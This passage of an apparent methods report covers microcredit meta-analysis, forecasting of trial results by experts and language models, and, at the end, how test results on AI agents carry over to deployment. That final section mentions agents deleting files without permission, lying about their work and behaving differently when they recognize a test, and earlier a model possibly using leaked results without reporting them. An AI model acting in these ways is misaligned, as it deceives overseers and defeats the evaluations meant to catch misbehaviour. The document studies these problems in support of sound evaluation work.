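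*An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) reports each microcredit trial's own estimate of the effect on household business profit, in dollars per two weeks, adjusted for local prices. The last two columns below illustrate Rubin's formula with an assumed spread of $8, which implies an overall mean of $5.9. They are not Meager's results.

| | Trial's estimate | Standard error | Pooling factor | Partially pooled estimate |
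|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnia | 37.5 | 19.8 | 0.86 | 10.3 |
| Ethiopia | 7.3 | 7.9 | 0.49 | 6.6 |
| India | 16.7 | 11.8 | 0.69 | 9.3 |
| Mexico | −4.5 | 5.9 | 0.35 | −0.9 |
| Mongolia | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.00 | −0.3 |
| Morocco | 17.5 | 11.4 | 0.67 | 9.7 |
| Philippines | 66.6 | 78.1 | 0.99 | 6.5 |

The Philippine estimate of $66.6 is so imprecise that it has almost no influence, even on the pooled estimate for the Philippines. Mongolia's is so precise that pooling hardly changes it. A classical meta-analysis, which weights each trial by its precision and assumes that the true effect is the same everywhere, would give Mongolia more than 99% of the weight and produce an average of −$0.3. If true effects vary between sites with a spread of $8, Mongolia gets 34%, because even a perfect measurement of one country's effect leaves the others uncertain.

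### The average and the eighth site

A ministry in an eighth country needs to know the effect there, which is harder to predict than the average over all such places. Suppose seven trials each have a standard error of 10, their mean is 5 and the between-site spread is known to be 8. The three intervals below answer different questions or make different assumptions:

| | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Average effect, assuming no differences between sites | −2 to 12 |
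| Average effect, allowing for a spread of 8 | −4 to 14 |
| Effect at the eighth site | −13 to 23 |

With a thousand trials instead of seven, the second interval would shrink to less than one point either side of the mean. The third would still extend almost 16 points either side, because more trials don't make the places more alike. An analyst who uses the interval for the average to forecast the result at the next site will therefore be overconfident, and more so as trials accumulate.

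### Household records and priors

Meager extended Rubin's model to use individual households:

y_ik ~ N(μ_k + τ_k T_ik, σ_yk²)

(μ_k, τ_k) ~ N((μ, τ), V)

y_ik is the outcome of household i at site k, and T_ik is 1 if the household is in the treatment group and 0 if it is in the control group. μ_k is the control group's mean at site k, and σ_yk measures how much outcomes vary among households there. The matrix V describes how much the control means and the effects each vary between sites, and how the two are correlated.

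The correlation can improve the estimates. If effects tend to be larger where profits are already high, a site's control group provides some information about its effect. Economic theory doesn't settle whether the correlation is positive or negative. It could be negative if the smallest businesses gain most from a loan, or positive if high profits are a sign of talented owners who would use a loan well.

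A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution for each unknown quantity before the data come in. Meager's prior for the overall mean effect is centred on zero with a standard deviation of $1,000, which is wide enough to allow almost any effect. The prior for the between-site spread puts half the probability below $10 and about 6% above $100. The prior for the correlation puts more probability near zero, because the two economic arguments imply opposite signs. Analysts can also build priors from experts' forecasts.

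The analysis needs priors because seven sites are too few to estimate precisely the spread of effects across sites. Even if each trial had measured its effect perfectly, an observed spread of $8 would be compatible with a true spread anywhere from about $5 to $18. Many classical methods treat the single most likely value as if it were known, which makes the final intervals too narrow. The Bayesian calculation instead averages over the plausible values, and the priors keep it from giving much weight to absurd ones.

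Meager found the results somewhat sensitive to the prior for V and, as a check, refitted the model without any correlation between control means and effects. The estimated average effect on revenue rose from $14.5 to $19.9, and the top of its 95% interval from $43.5 to $60.1. The effect on profit changed less, from $6.8 to $7.3. The conclusions were similar, but the estimates, particularly for revenue, are not precise to the nearest dollar.

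### What the trials showed together

The table gives Meager's estimates of the average effect, alongside those from a single regression that assumes the same effect at every site:

| | Hierarchical model ($) | 95% interval | Full pooling ($) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 6.8 | −3.0 to 24.5 | 7.3 | −1.8 to 16.3 |
| Business spending | 6.7 | −2.3 to 22.1 | 13.0 | −2.6 to 28.6 |
| Revenue | 14.5 | −1.4 to 43.5 | 22.5 | 4.6 to 40.4 |
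| Household consumption | 3.4 | −6.3 to 13.2 | 4.6 | −1.1 to 10.4 |
| Consumer durables | 1.8 | −3.9 to 8.3 | 2.3 | −23.9 to 28.5 |
| Temptation goods | −0.8 | −3.3 to 1.3 | −0.6 | −1.1 to −0.2 |

Temptation goods are things like alcohol, cigarettes and chocolate, and a fall in spending on them is usually considered a benefit. The average effects were typically about 5% of the control group's mean. The control group's profit averaged $95 every two weeks, so a gain of $6.8 would not make a poor household prosperous. Meager estimated about a 15% chance that the average effect on profit is negative, and at most a 15% chance that it reaches $13.

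Under the model, access to microcredit at the next site has a 25% chance of lowering average profit, a 50% chance of raising it by between $0 and $11, and a 25% chance of raising it by more. The 95% interval for the next site is almost three times as wide as the one from full pooling. The seven trials are good evidence that microcredit won't transform household profits in a similar eighth country, but they leave considerable doubt about whether it will raise them.

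Meager concluded that the trials had "reasonable external validity", partly because about 60% of the observed variation in effects was sampling variation. That figure averages three measures over six outcomes. Only one of the measures, the pooling factor defined above, directly measures the share of variance that comes from sampling. It ranges from 0.2 for temptation goods to 0.5 for profit, revenue and two other outcomes, and averages about 0.4, so by this measure most of the variation between the trials was real. The other two, which average about 0.6 and 0.8, measure how far the model moved each estimate towards the mean and how much of the information was common to all sites.

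The middle half of the forecast for profit, $0 to $11, corresponds to a standard deviation of about $8, which is more than the average effect but small compared with the control mean of $95. Meager also points out that the control groups differed greatly between countries, with pooling factors close to zero, so the trials did not agree merely because their populations were alike. But an intervention that does little anywhere will have similar effects in very different places, so this agreement doesn't show that the results of a more powerful programme would carry over equally well.

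### What reviewers had expected

Six of the seven trials appeared in one 2015 journal issue, with an introduction by the economists Abhijit Banerjee, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman. They expected the combined trials to show significant increases in business size and profit, and they described a fall in spending on temptation goods and entertainment as a robust finding. They also said their review was no substitute for a formal analysis.

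Their guess about profit was reasonable, since several trials had found sizeable gains that were each too imprecise to be significant, and combining trials usually improves precision. But the most precise trials had found effects close to zero. Full pooling found a significant rise in revenue and a significant fall in temptation spending, but no significant rise in profit. In the hierarchical model, which allows for real differences between the sites, none of these effects was clearly different from zero.

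In 2015, Lant Pritchett and Justin Sandefur made the opposite mistake. They compared the trials' separate estimates and concluded that microcredit's effects varied a great deal from place to place. Meager argues that they overstated how much the effects varied because they did not separate sampling variation from real differences.

### Households that already had a business

All the trials recorded whether households already ran a business, but most did not report separate results for those that did. Meager estimated separate effects for the two groups. Among households without an existing business, access to microcredit had almost no effect on profit at any site. Among those with one, the effect was much larger on average but also varied much more from site to site. An earlier version of the analysis, *Understanding the Impact of Microcredit Expansions* (Meager 2015), attributed almost all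 the variation between countries to the 27% of households that already had a business.

The Indian trial found a large and statistically significant benefit for households that already had businesses. But in the combined analysis, the effect on these households was about the same as on others at some sites and apparently much worse at others, and the predicted range for this difference at a new site comfortably includes zero. Researchers who test many subgroups in one trial will find some that respond well by chance, and checking the same subgroups in other trials is a good way to discover this.

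Business experience is therefore an effect modifier, but reweighting by it would not be enough to predict the result at a new site, because experienced households responded differently in different countries.

### Interest rates and loan sizes

Knowing why the effect was larger at some sites would be useful, but Meager had eight site characteristics to consider and only seven sites. With that many characteristics, an ordinary regression could fit the seven effects perfectly even if the characteristics were random numbers. Meager instead used ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients, so a characteristic gets a large coefficient only if it improves the fit considerably. Meager then interpreted only the ranking of the characteristics.

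The best predictors of a site's effects were the interest rate, the loan size and whether the lender targeted women. Effects tended to be smaller where rates were higher, loans were larger and lenders did target women. Whether the trial randomized individuals or communities mattered less, as did the amount of microcredit already available. Meager took this as a sign that the remaining variation came from economic differences and not from how researchers ran the trials.

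This is weak evidence for any particular explanation. Ethiopia had both the lowest interest rate and by far the largest loans, while Mexico had the highest rate and the smallest loans, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. *Understanding the Average Impact of Microcredit*, Meager's summary for general readers in Microeconomic Insights, warns that the correlations don't show causes, because many unrecorded differences between the sites could produce the same pattern. A lender that cut its interest rate might therefore not see a larger effect.

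### One household in Mexico

An average can depend heavily on a few households, especially for an outcome like profit, where many households earn nothing and a few earn a great deal. Broderick and colleagues developed a way to measure this dependence. Rerunning the analysis without each possible group of four households, in a sample of only 400, would take more than 33 years at one second per run. So for each household, they calculate how much the estimate would change if that household counted slightly less. They add up the changes for the most influential households to predict the effect of removing them, then rerun the analysis once without those households to check.

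In Mexico, removing one household out of 16,561 changed the estimated effect on profit from −$4.5 to $0.4. Removing 15 changed it to $7.0, which was statistically significant. In each of the seven trials, removing less than 1% of the households could change either the sign of the effect or its significance.

This is less alarming than it sounds, because the method uses everyone's results to select the households whose removal would change the estimate most. Losing 15 households at random would rarely have such an effect. The original Mexican estimate had a standard error of $5.9, so its sign was already uncertain. Pooling also reduces the influence of any one household. With the between-site spread held at $8, dropping the Mexican household would raise the average in the worked example only from $5.9 to about $6.5.

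Still, Broderick and colleagues' point matters for transport, because a new population will always differ somewhat from the old one, for instance in how many very profitable businesses it has. Standard errors don't measure how sensitive a result is to removing a small part of the sample. This sensitivity arises when an effect is small compared with how much the data vary, and it doesn't disappear in larger samples. Some results are much less sensitive. For example, Broderick and colleagues had to remove between 2% and 7% of the sample to reverse the estimated benefit of a Mexican cash-transfer programme to poor households.

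In a later paper, *Aggregating Distributional Treatment Effects*, Meager dealt with extreme profits by modelling the whole distribution of profit. The model divides households into those that made a loss, broke even or made a profit, and allows for a few very large losses and profits. It also allows microcredit to change both the share of households in each group and the size of their losses or profits. Meager found almost no effect between the 5th and 75th percentiles of profit and large but very uncertain effects near the top, especially among households with business experience. A small average gain could therefore come from large gains by a few households while most gain nothing.

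Even this model was sensitive to small changes in the data. Broderick and colleagues fitted an approximate version of it to about 35,000 households and estimated that microcredit increased typical profits by about 8% among households that made a profit. Removing 74 households reversed the sign of that estimate, and removing 31 reversed the sign of the estimated effect on losses.

The between-country spread, which determines how far the results can be carried to a new country, was also sensitive to removing a few households. Removing 177 households, or 0.5%, made the estimated spread about 7 times as large for the effect on profits and about 11 times as large for the effect on losses. Broderick and colleagues also looked for households whose removal would make the spread much smaller, but removing the ones their approximation picked made it larger. There is also no dependable check yet for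 models fitted by simulation, the method Meager used. Nguyen, Giordano and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity of MCMC-based analyses to small-data removal*, developed a check that was accurate for simple regressions but had mixed results for hierarchical models.

### Is the next site like the others?

The forecast for an eighth site assumes that the sites are exchangeable, which means that they may differ, but nothing known in advance indicates which will have larger effects. This assumption is debatable even for the original seven, since an economist might well have expected smaller effects from loans at 100% interest than from loans at 12%. The model could include the interest rate and assume exchangeability only among sites with the same rate, but seven sites are too few to do this reliably.

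The assumption is harder to defend for new sites that differ in kind from those in the trials. Meager warns that the forecast may not apply to places where nobody could have run a randomized trial, and leaves policymakers to judge whether their setting is comparable. For example, a phone app that lends to strangers within minutes may not be comparable to a village branch with weekly repayments.

The model also assumes that true effects follow a normal distribution across sites. Meager cites research showing that estimates of the mean and spread are usually reliable even when the assumption is false, but a forecast for one site also depends on the distribution's shape. Suppose microcredit raises profit by $2 in six out of seven countries and by $35 in the seventh. The mean is $6.7 and the spread $11.5, so a normal distribution would give a new country a 39% chance of gaining more than $10,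 when the true chance is one in seven (14%). Researchers with only seven imprecise estimates could hardly tell the two distributions apart.

Meager's estimates of the average changed little when any one trial was left out, so no single trial determines the average. A stricter test of the forecast would be to predict each trial's result from the other six and count how many results fell inside their predicted intervals. Even this test could reveal only a serious failure, because it would involve just seven predictions.

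### Pooling and selection diagrams

To pool results, an analyst must assume that the target differs from the sources about as much as they differ from one another, and must know of nothing that sets the target apart. Selection diagrams rely on nearly the opposite kind of assumption, since the analyst must know which mechanisms are the same in the source and the target.

If every mechanism might differ between two countries, a diagram gives no way to use one country's trial in the other, but pooling can still give a range for the effect based on how much it has varied so far. However, pooling needs several trials to estimate that variation, while a diagram can work with one. Pooling can also be badly wrong when it ignores what the analyst knows about the mechanisms. In the earlier example of a drug that acts through a biomarker, the effect in the target was far larger than in either source.

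Analysts can also adjust for the differences they understand and pool over the rest. Suppose access to microcredit does nothing for households without a business, but raises profit by $25 on average for households with one, with a between-site spread of $20. In a new country where half the households have a business, the predicted effect is 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $25 = $12.50, with a spread of 0.5 × $20 = $10. In a country where only a tenth have one, the prediction is $2.50 with a spread of $2. Census figures on business ownership change both the prediction and its uncertainty, but analysts still need the earlier trials to estimate how much the effect on households with a business varies between countries.

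## How well do people forecast the results of experiments in new settings?

A ministry with too few earlier trials to pool and no causal diagram it trusts can still ask knowledgeable people what they expect. Their forecasts can be an informal kind of transport. For example, economists predicting how much a tutoring programme will raise test scores in Kenya might start from the good results of similar programmes in India, lower their estimate because they expect larger classes in Kenya, and then raise it a little because the tutors will be better trained.

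The economists don't write these adjustments down, so critics can't dispute them one at a time, as they can the arrows in a selection diagram. But forecasters can allow for things that no dataset records, such as how reliably the ministry pays its tutors. Their forecasts are also easy to score once the trial ends.

### Forecasts for 100 projects

The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Eva Vivalt founded the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers describe a study and ask others to predict its results before they are out. The studies' subjects range from tax exemptions on food in Papua New Guinea to an AI mental health app in Mexico. By mid-2026, the site had collected 76,313 predictions about 150 studies.

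*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed all 100 projects posted from 2020 to 2024. More than 4,700 people made 53,298 forecasts, and 66 of the projects had results to compare them with. On average, forecasters overestimated treatment effects, and Vivalt advises funders and policymakers to cut forecast effects by about half. But the average forecast was quite predictive of the actual effect, so treatments that people expected to work better generally did.

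Forecasts can be informative and still be no more accurate than predicting no effect for every treatment. Suppose three treatments raise scores by 1, 3 and 8 points, and forecasters predict 2, 6 and 16. The forecasts rank the treatments correctly, and halving them would make them exact. But they miss by 1, 3 and 8 points, the same errors as predicting no effect.

This may be why other researchers have reached more pessimistic conclusions. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) analysed five studies in which 640 professional behavioural scientists predicted experimental results. The scientists did no better than simple rules such as "behavioral interventions have no effect", and often did worse. *Predicting Social Science Results* (Evans, Imai and Toussaert, 2025) collected 104 papers with forecasts of more than 3,000 outcomes. The results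 differed significantly from the average forecast more often than from zero.

Both findings are about uncorrected forecasts. Forecasts that are all double the true effect can still be used to choose between two treatments, because doubling doesn't change the ranking. Real forecasts aren't all wrong by the same factor, and Evans and colleagues found that only some ways of combining them picked the better of two policies more often than chance.

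### Lost wallets

Halving is a correction for the average forecast and can fail badly in a particular case. Evans and colleagues give the example of an experiment published in 2019, in which researchers handed supposedly lost wallets to strangers and counted how many tried to return them. Some wallets were empty and others contained money. The researchers also asked economists to predict the results:

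| | No money | $13 | $94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | 69% | 69% | 66% |
| Actual return rate | 39% | 57% | 66% |

The economists predicted exactly how often wallets containing $94 would be returned, but they misjudged the effect of the money. They expected it to lower the return rate by 3 percentage points, and it raised the rate by 27. Halving the predicted effect would still have left a decrease of 1.5 points. A forecaster can therefore know a good deal about how people behave in a setting and still misjudge what a treatment will change there. Asking forecasters to predict the outcome separately with and without the treatment makes this kind of mistake easier to find.

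### Who forecasts well?

DellaVigna and Vivalt found that academics made slightly more accurate forecasts than other people, but that expertise in a study's own field made no difference. An analyst therefore doesn't need to recruit only specialists in that field as forecasters.

The general public may forecast less accurately. Grewenig, Gruendler and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, asked 127 professional economists and a representative sample of 6,200 German households to predict the results of an experiment on education policy. The households were far less accurate than the economists about both average outcomes and treatment effects. The non-academics on the prediction platform had chosen to forecast research, so they probably knew more about it than a typical household does.

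People with more practice at forecasting are not always more accurate. A paid panel that forecast most of the platform's studies was more accurate than other users, but people outside the panel who returned for several studies were not. Past scores are a better guide to a person's accuracy than their job title, because forecasters who did well on one study also tended to do well on others. DellaVigna and Vivalt used this pattern to identify a group of "superforecasters".

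People who said they were sure of their forecasts were less accurate on average. Vivalt explains that some people are habitually overconfident, and that better forecasters tend to express more doubt. When the same person was more confident about one forecast than another, the more confident forecast was slightly more likely to be accurate. An analyst who gives extra weight to confident people will therefore make the average forecast worse, unless he or she also knows how confident each person usually is.

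### What averaging can remove

DellaVigna and another economist, Devin Pope, ran an experiment in which online workers scored points by pressing two keys in turn, with different payments and encouragements. They asked several groups to predict the average score under each treatment. Slate Star Codex Abridged gives the average errors, in points:

| | One person | Average of 5 people | Average of 20 people |
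|---|---|---|---|
| Academic experts | 169 | 114 | 99 |
| Undergraduates | 187 | 115 | 95 |

Random guesses missed by about 416 points. A single professor was slightly more accurate than a single undergraduate, but much less accurate than five undergraduates together.

Most of the gain came from the first five people. A simple model explains why. Each forecast contains an error that everyone shares and an error of that person's own, and only the personal errors cancel out when an analyst averages n forecasts:

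(error of the average)² ≈ (shared error)² + (personal error)² / n

Fitting this formula to the errors for one and five people gives a shared error of about 95 points for the experts and 88 for the undergraduates. For groups of 20, the formula predicts errors of 100 points for experts and 96 for undergraduates, and the actual errors were 99 and 95. This calculation is rough because the formula is for squared errors and the table shows average ones. But if it is about right, a thousand forecasters would do hardly any better than 20.

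### When everyone makes the same mistake

Experts may share beliefs about how well results carry over to new settings. In *Stability of Experimental Results* (2022), DellaVigna and Pope repeated the key-pressing experiment to see how its results changed with the population, place and task, and asked experts to predict how much they would change. The results were the same across demographic groups, so the experts, who had expected more variation, overestimated the importance of demographics at least for this experiment. The results did differ when the task changed, mostly because the new task made them noisier. An agency that overestimated demographic differences in the same way could pay for a separate trial for each group when it didn't need to.

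In 2025, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, published a trial in which 16 experienced software developers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Beforehand, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. Economists predicted a cut of 39%, and machine-learning experts 38%. But the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. Afterward, they still believed that AI had cut their time by about 20%.

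All three groups expected a gain, so no weighted average of their forecasts could have been right. Even the developers, who knew the setting best, got the direction wrong. Halving the forecasts would still have predicted a saving of between 12% and 20%. AI tools have improved so much since early 2025 that the 19% slowdown no longer describes them, but the episode is still a good reason not to treat agreement between different kinds of expert as independent confirmation.

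Forecasters' shared error probably comes partly from the published literature, because journals prefer studies that found large effects. Ganong, Garg and Kasy (2026), in *Literature Review and Evidence Aggregation*, corrected for selective publication in several examples from economics, and the average effect fell to between 12% and 21% of the simple mean. In those cases, a forecast equal to the simple mean would have been about five to eight times too high. If these examples are typical, forecasters whose predictions are only about twice the actual effect are already discounting much of what they read.

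People may also overestimate an effect because they picture someone for whom the treatment works. Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026) recommend thinking about the whole distribution of effects before settling on an average. If a fifth of pupils attend the tutoring and gain 10 points, and the rest never attend, the average effect is 2 points. A forecaster who imagines a pupil in a tutoring session may start from 10 and not lower the estimate enough.

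### Language models as forecasters

Researchers can now ask a language model for hundreds of forecasts in an afternoon. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave six models the plans that researchers had registered before running their studies and asked them to forecast the effect on each outcome. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers, almost all of which report randomized trials.

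Vivalt measured effects in standard deviations of the outcome, so that an effect on income and one on test scores could share a scale. For the newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, half the forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the result. The table compares average squared errors on the 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026:

| | Training knowledge ends | Average squared error |
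|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 0.030 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.023 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | 0.023 |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | 0.021 |
| Predicting the mean effect in the other papers | | 0.035 |
| Predicting zero | | 0.040 |

Part of each error is chance variation in the trial, which no forecaster could predict. On the questions where Vivalt could subtract this variation, GPT-6 Astra's average squared error was 0.015, compared with 0.038 for predicting zero.

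The models also exaggerated effects less than people do. In a line fitted to GPT-6 Astra's forecasts, the actual effect rose by 0.86 for each unit of predicted effect, so its forecasts needed to shrink by about a seventh rather than by half. However, the people and the models forecast different studies, and Vivalt's comparisons are with simple rules, not with people answering the same questions.

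Vivalt also asked the models for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it between 75% and 83% of the time, but GPT-5.1's did so only 65% of the time. Wider ranges went with larger errors, so a range's width was a useful guide to a forecast's accuracy, unlike the confidence of the human forecasters. A model could achieve some of this from the intended sample size alone, which a plan often includes, because small trials give noisy results whatever the treatment does.

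### Ruling out leaked results

A model may appear to forecast a result that was in its training data or that it found online. To prevent this, Vivalt used only papers whose results first became public after the models' training data ended, and gave the models no internet access. Results often circulate in talks and abstracts long before publication, so Vivalt also searched conferences, researchers' websites and the news, and excluded any paper whose results had been disclosed earlier. Vivalt also asked the models whether they recalled any results. They reported recalling none from the remaining papers, but did recall some from the excluded ones.

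A model might still use leaked results without reporting them. This should make its forecasts unusually accurate, so Vivalt removed the papers that each model had forecast best, up to half of the sample. The models' forecasts for the remaining papers were still more accurate than using the mean effect in the other papers as the forecast.

The older models' results also suggest that leaks in the last few months before release don't explain GPT-6 Astra's accuracy. If they did, the older models should have done much worse. GPT-5.1's knowledge ended about 19 months before the papers in the table appeared, and it still beat both simple rules. Claude Opus 4.6's ended about eight months before, and it did almost as well as GPT-6 Astra.

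It is harder to know how far the finding extends. Vivalt could match and standardize only about a tenth of the original 14,103 questions well enough to use. The results of studies with detailed plans were generally easier to forecast, and these studies may be unusually predictable in other ways. A handful of papers accounted for much of the total error, and those papers matter more than the median to someone relying on a single forecast.

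The Agency Fund's *Forecast the results of social science RCTs* announces a contest that should provide a stricter test. Teams will compete for $500,000 in prizes by predicting the results of forthcoming randomized trials from the trials' plans. The first round opens in December 2026. The organizers warn that models trained on the published literature inherit its bias towards large effects. If so, models and human experts could make the same error, and their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seems.

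### Simulating the participants

Another approach is to have a model play each participant and run the experiment on the simulated people. The result depends heavily on what the model is told about each participant. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) compared several kinds of simulation with real participants in five experiments. In one case, the real participants showed no significant effect, but simulations based on demographic facts produced a significant positive effect and those based on survey answers produced a significant negative one. Simulations based on long interviews agreed with the real participants. Five experiments are too few to show that interviews would be enough in general.

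Training a model on past experiments also improves its predictions. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained a model on data from 210 experiments. Its predicted responses for new studies were 26% closer to the real ones than before the training. When the training data included other conditions of the same study, the improvement was 71%. A new site can resemble either a new condition of a familiar study or a new study, depending on what has changed.

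### Putting a forecast to use

The simplest use of forecasts is to plan a trial. If forecasters expect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, a trial with about 800 participants would have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the true effect is only 0.1, the trial needs about 3,100 participants for the same chance, because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect. DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend shrinking the average forecast and giving more weight to forecasters with good records, and show that this can improve a trial's chance of detecting an effect.

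A corrected forecast can also serve as a prior, including in a hierarchical model like Meager's. The analyst then has to decide how much to trust it. Suppose 25 people forecast 0.2 on average, which the analyst halves to 0.1, and a small pilot at the new site finds 0.25 with a standard error of 0.1. If corrected forecasts have typically missed by 0.12, weighting each figure by its precision gives

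(0.1/0.12² + 0.25/0.1²) / (1/0.12² + 1/0.1²) ≈ 0.19

The 0.12 has to come from comparing earlier forecasts with results, not from how much the 25 people disagreed, because their disagreement doesn't measure the error they share. If their corrected forecasts had a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of the average would be 0.02. Using 0.02 in place of 0.12 would be a serious mistake that moved the combined estimate to 0.11 and gave the pilot almost no weight.

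The calculation also assumes that the forecasters hadn't seen the pilot. If they had, the analyst would count the pilot's results twice. The same problem arises when an analyst combines expert forecasts with a transported estimate from a trial that the experts all know.

Researchers can ask people for a full prior instead of a single number. *How Do Policymakers Update* describes an experiment in which policymakers spread probability over a range of possible effects for each programme. This shows whether someone who expects a gain of 5 points also thinks that harm is possible. The stated ranges still need to be checked against results, because confidence was a poor guide to accuracy on the prediction platform.

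Forecasts also make surprises easier to recognize. A post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog describes how people tend to call a result obvious once they have heard it, whether the programme worked or not. DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020), in *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, suggest recording forecasts in advance as a benchmark for null results. If experts expected a gain of 10 points and a precise trial finds none, they should also revise their forecasts for similar sites.

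Forecasts can help an agency that can afford only one more trial choose where to run it. Suppose a programme is worth its cost if it raises employment by more than 5 points. The corrected forecasts are 12 points for one town, 1 for another and 6 for a third, and similar forecasts have typically missed by about 3 points. A trial in the third town is the most likely to change a decision, because only its forecast is within 3 points of the threshold. Vivalt similarly suggests concentrating research where language models' forecasts are most uncertain and where an answer could change policy.

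An agency that runs trials only where forecasters disagree will never discover an error they all share. It should therefore run some trials at sites picked at random, including ones where the forecasters see no need for a trial.

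## What assumptions would carry a result from agent tests to open deployment?

An AI agent is a model that works on a task over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, and acting on the results. Before releasing an agent, developers test it in controlled conditions, partly to learn how often it will misbehave, for example by deleting files without permission or lying about its work. The tests are the source setting, and ordinary use is the target. The units are situations in which the agent acts, rather than people.

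*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives three requirements for inferring deployment behaviour from tests: enough tests to tell real differences from chance, inputs that represent deployment, and results that hold beyond the test items used. Researchers can use a selection diagram to break the last two into assumptions they can check one at a time. Except where a source is named, the diagram, assumptions and calculations below are this report's own application of Pearl and Bareinboim's rules to agents, and the rates are invented.

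### The diagram

The treatment X is the agent, meaning the model with its tools and instructions. The outcome Y is whether the agent misbehaves. The context C covers the task, the state of the files and tools, the oversight (such as a person who approves payments) and how users have reacted so far. R is whether the agent recognizes that it is in a test.

```
                S
                ↓
Agent  ───→  Context  ───→  Conduct
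  │             ↓              ↑
  └─────→  Recognition  ───────┘
                ↑
                S
```

The drawing leaves out a direct arrow from the agent to its conduct. Context and recognition lie between the two because the agent influences both. Users give harder tasks to a more capable agent, an agent that edits a file changes what it will find there later, and a newer model may recognize a test that its predecessor did not. The upper selection node marks the difference in the mix of contexts between tests and deployment. The lower one marks cues, such as an obviously fictional company, that tests may contain but deployment lacks.

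The assumption that no selection node points at conduct is easier to defend here than in a medical trial, because a developer can run exactly the same program in both settings, while the patients in New York and Los Angeles are different people.

Context and recognition together are S-admissible, so

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_c Σ_r P(y | do(x), c, r) P*(c, r | do(x))

The tests supply the first factor. The second factor, how often this agent would meet each combination in deployment, depends on the agent, just as the cholesterol weights depended on the drug. Nobody can observe these frequencies before release, so developers usually substitute those from an earlier agent.

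A simple calculation, which reweights the test results by those contexts and ignores recognition, needs six assumptions:

- The deployed agent is the one that researchers tested.
- It misbehaves equally often in the same context in both settings, apart from any effect of recognizing a test.
- The tests include every kind of context found in deployment.
- Researchers measure conduct in the same way in both settings.
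- Users and other agents don't adapt to the new agent in ways that change the mix of contexts.
- The agent doesn't change its conduct because it recognizes a test.

The second assumption concerns the misbehaviour rate itself, not just the difference between two agents.

### What supports each assumption, and what breaks it

Developers can support the first assumption by recording the exact versions of the model, tools and instructions, and by retesting after any change. A shared product name is poor evidence that two systems are the same. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, points out that a base model, the same model connected to a database, and a complete application that checks citations are different systems. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a provider may update a model during a study. Kirgis,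 Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, cite evidence that agents keep improving at cybersecurity tasks as the amount of text they are allowed to read and write grows over several orders of magnitude. A test that stops early may therefore measure a weaker agent than the one customers run.

Whether an agent behaves the same way in the same context depends on how finely researchers describe contexts. The label "failing tools" might cover a brief timeout in the tests and a corrupted database in deployment, just as the same level of language skill could reflect different ages. The most direct check is to recreate real deployment contexts in the test environment and compare the agent's behavior there with its behavior in deployment. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) made this comparison at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before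 Release by Simulating Deployment*, and could therefore separate errors due to the test environment from errors due to a change in contexts.

Training an agent on similar tests can also break this assumption. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues observe in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) that developers who can specify a task precisely enough to use it as a benchmark can also train an agent to do well on it. The agent may then do better on the test than on deployment tasks that fit the same description.

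The third assumption is positivity. Drawing contexts at random from recent use supports it, but only for the kinds of use in the records. Williams and colleagues left out business customers and conversations with file attachments, so their estimates best describe the remaining traffic. A new agent may also attract uses that no record contains. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves that testers who see only a model's outputs cannot reliably estimate its risk if the dangerous contexts are too rare in their tests. For example, a self-driving car might be tested mostly in dry weather and then used in a snowy region. If one test drive in 10,000 involves snow, 1,000 drives have about a 90% chance of including none.

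The fourth assumption often depends on another language model, because developers use one to judge the transcripts. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) explains how a judge's scores can become misleading even when the prompts are identical, because a new model may write in a different style that the judge is biased towards. The paper proposes getting trusted labels for a sample of the new model's responses and checking whether the judge's calibrated scores are right on average. If they aren't, evaluators should recalibrate the judge or not report the rate.

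If the analyst reweights the test results to match deployment, the labelled sample has to show that the judge is accurate within each kind of context, not only on average over the test suite. A judge might overstate the rate of misbehaviour by 1 point in routine contexts and understate it by 1 point when tools fail. These errors cancel in a suite with equal numbers of each context, but in a deployment where 98% of contexts are routine, the judge would overstate the rate by 0.96 points.

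Adaptation to a new agent is hard to rule out before release. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, note that models, users and tasks change in response to one another. People may trust a better agent with more ambitious jobs, in which tools fail more often. A developer could give the new agent to a random 1% of users and compare their contexts with everyone else's. But a small release wouldn't reveal changes that may happen only once the agent is common, such as websites blocking agents or fraudsters learning to trick them.

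### From a test suite to a deployment rate

Suppose an agent misbehaves in 0.1% of routine contexts and in 4% of contexts with failing tools. Its developers want to see how it handles trouble, so half of their tests involve failing tools. The test suite reports a rate of

0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 4% = 2.05%

In deployment, 98% of contexts are routine and tools fail in the other 2%. If all six assumptions hold, the deployment rate is

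0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 4% = 0.178%

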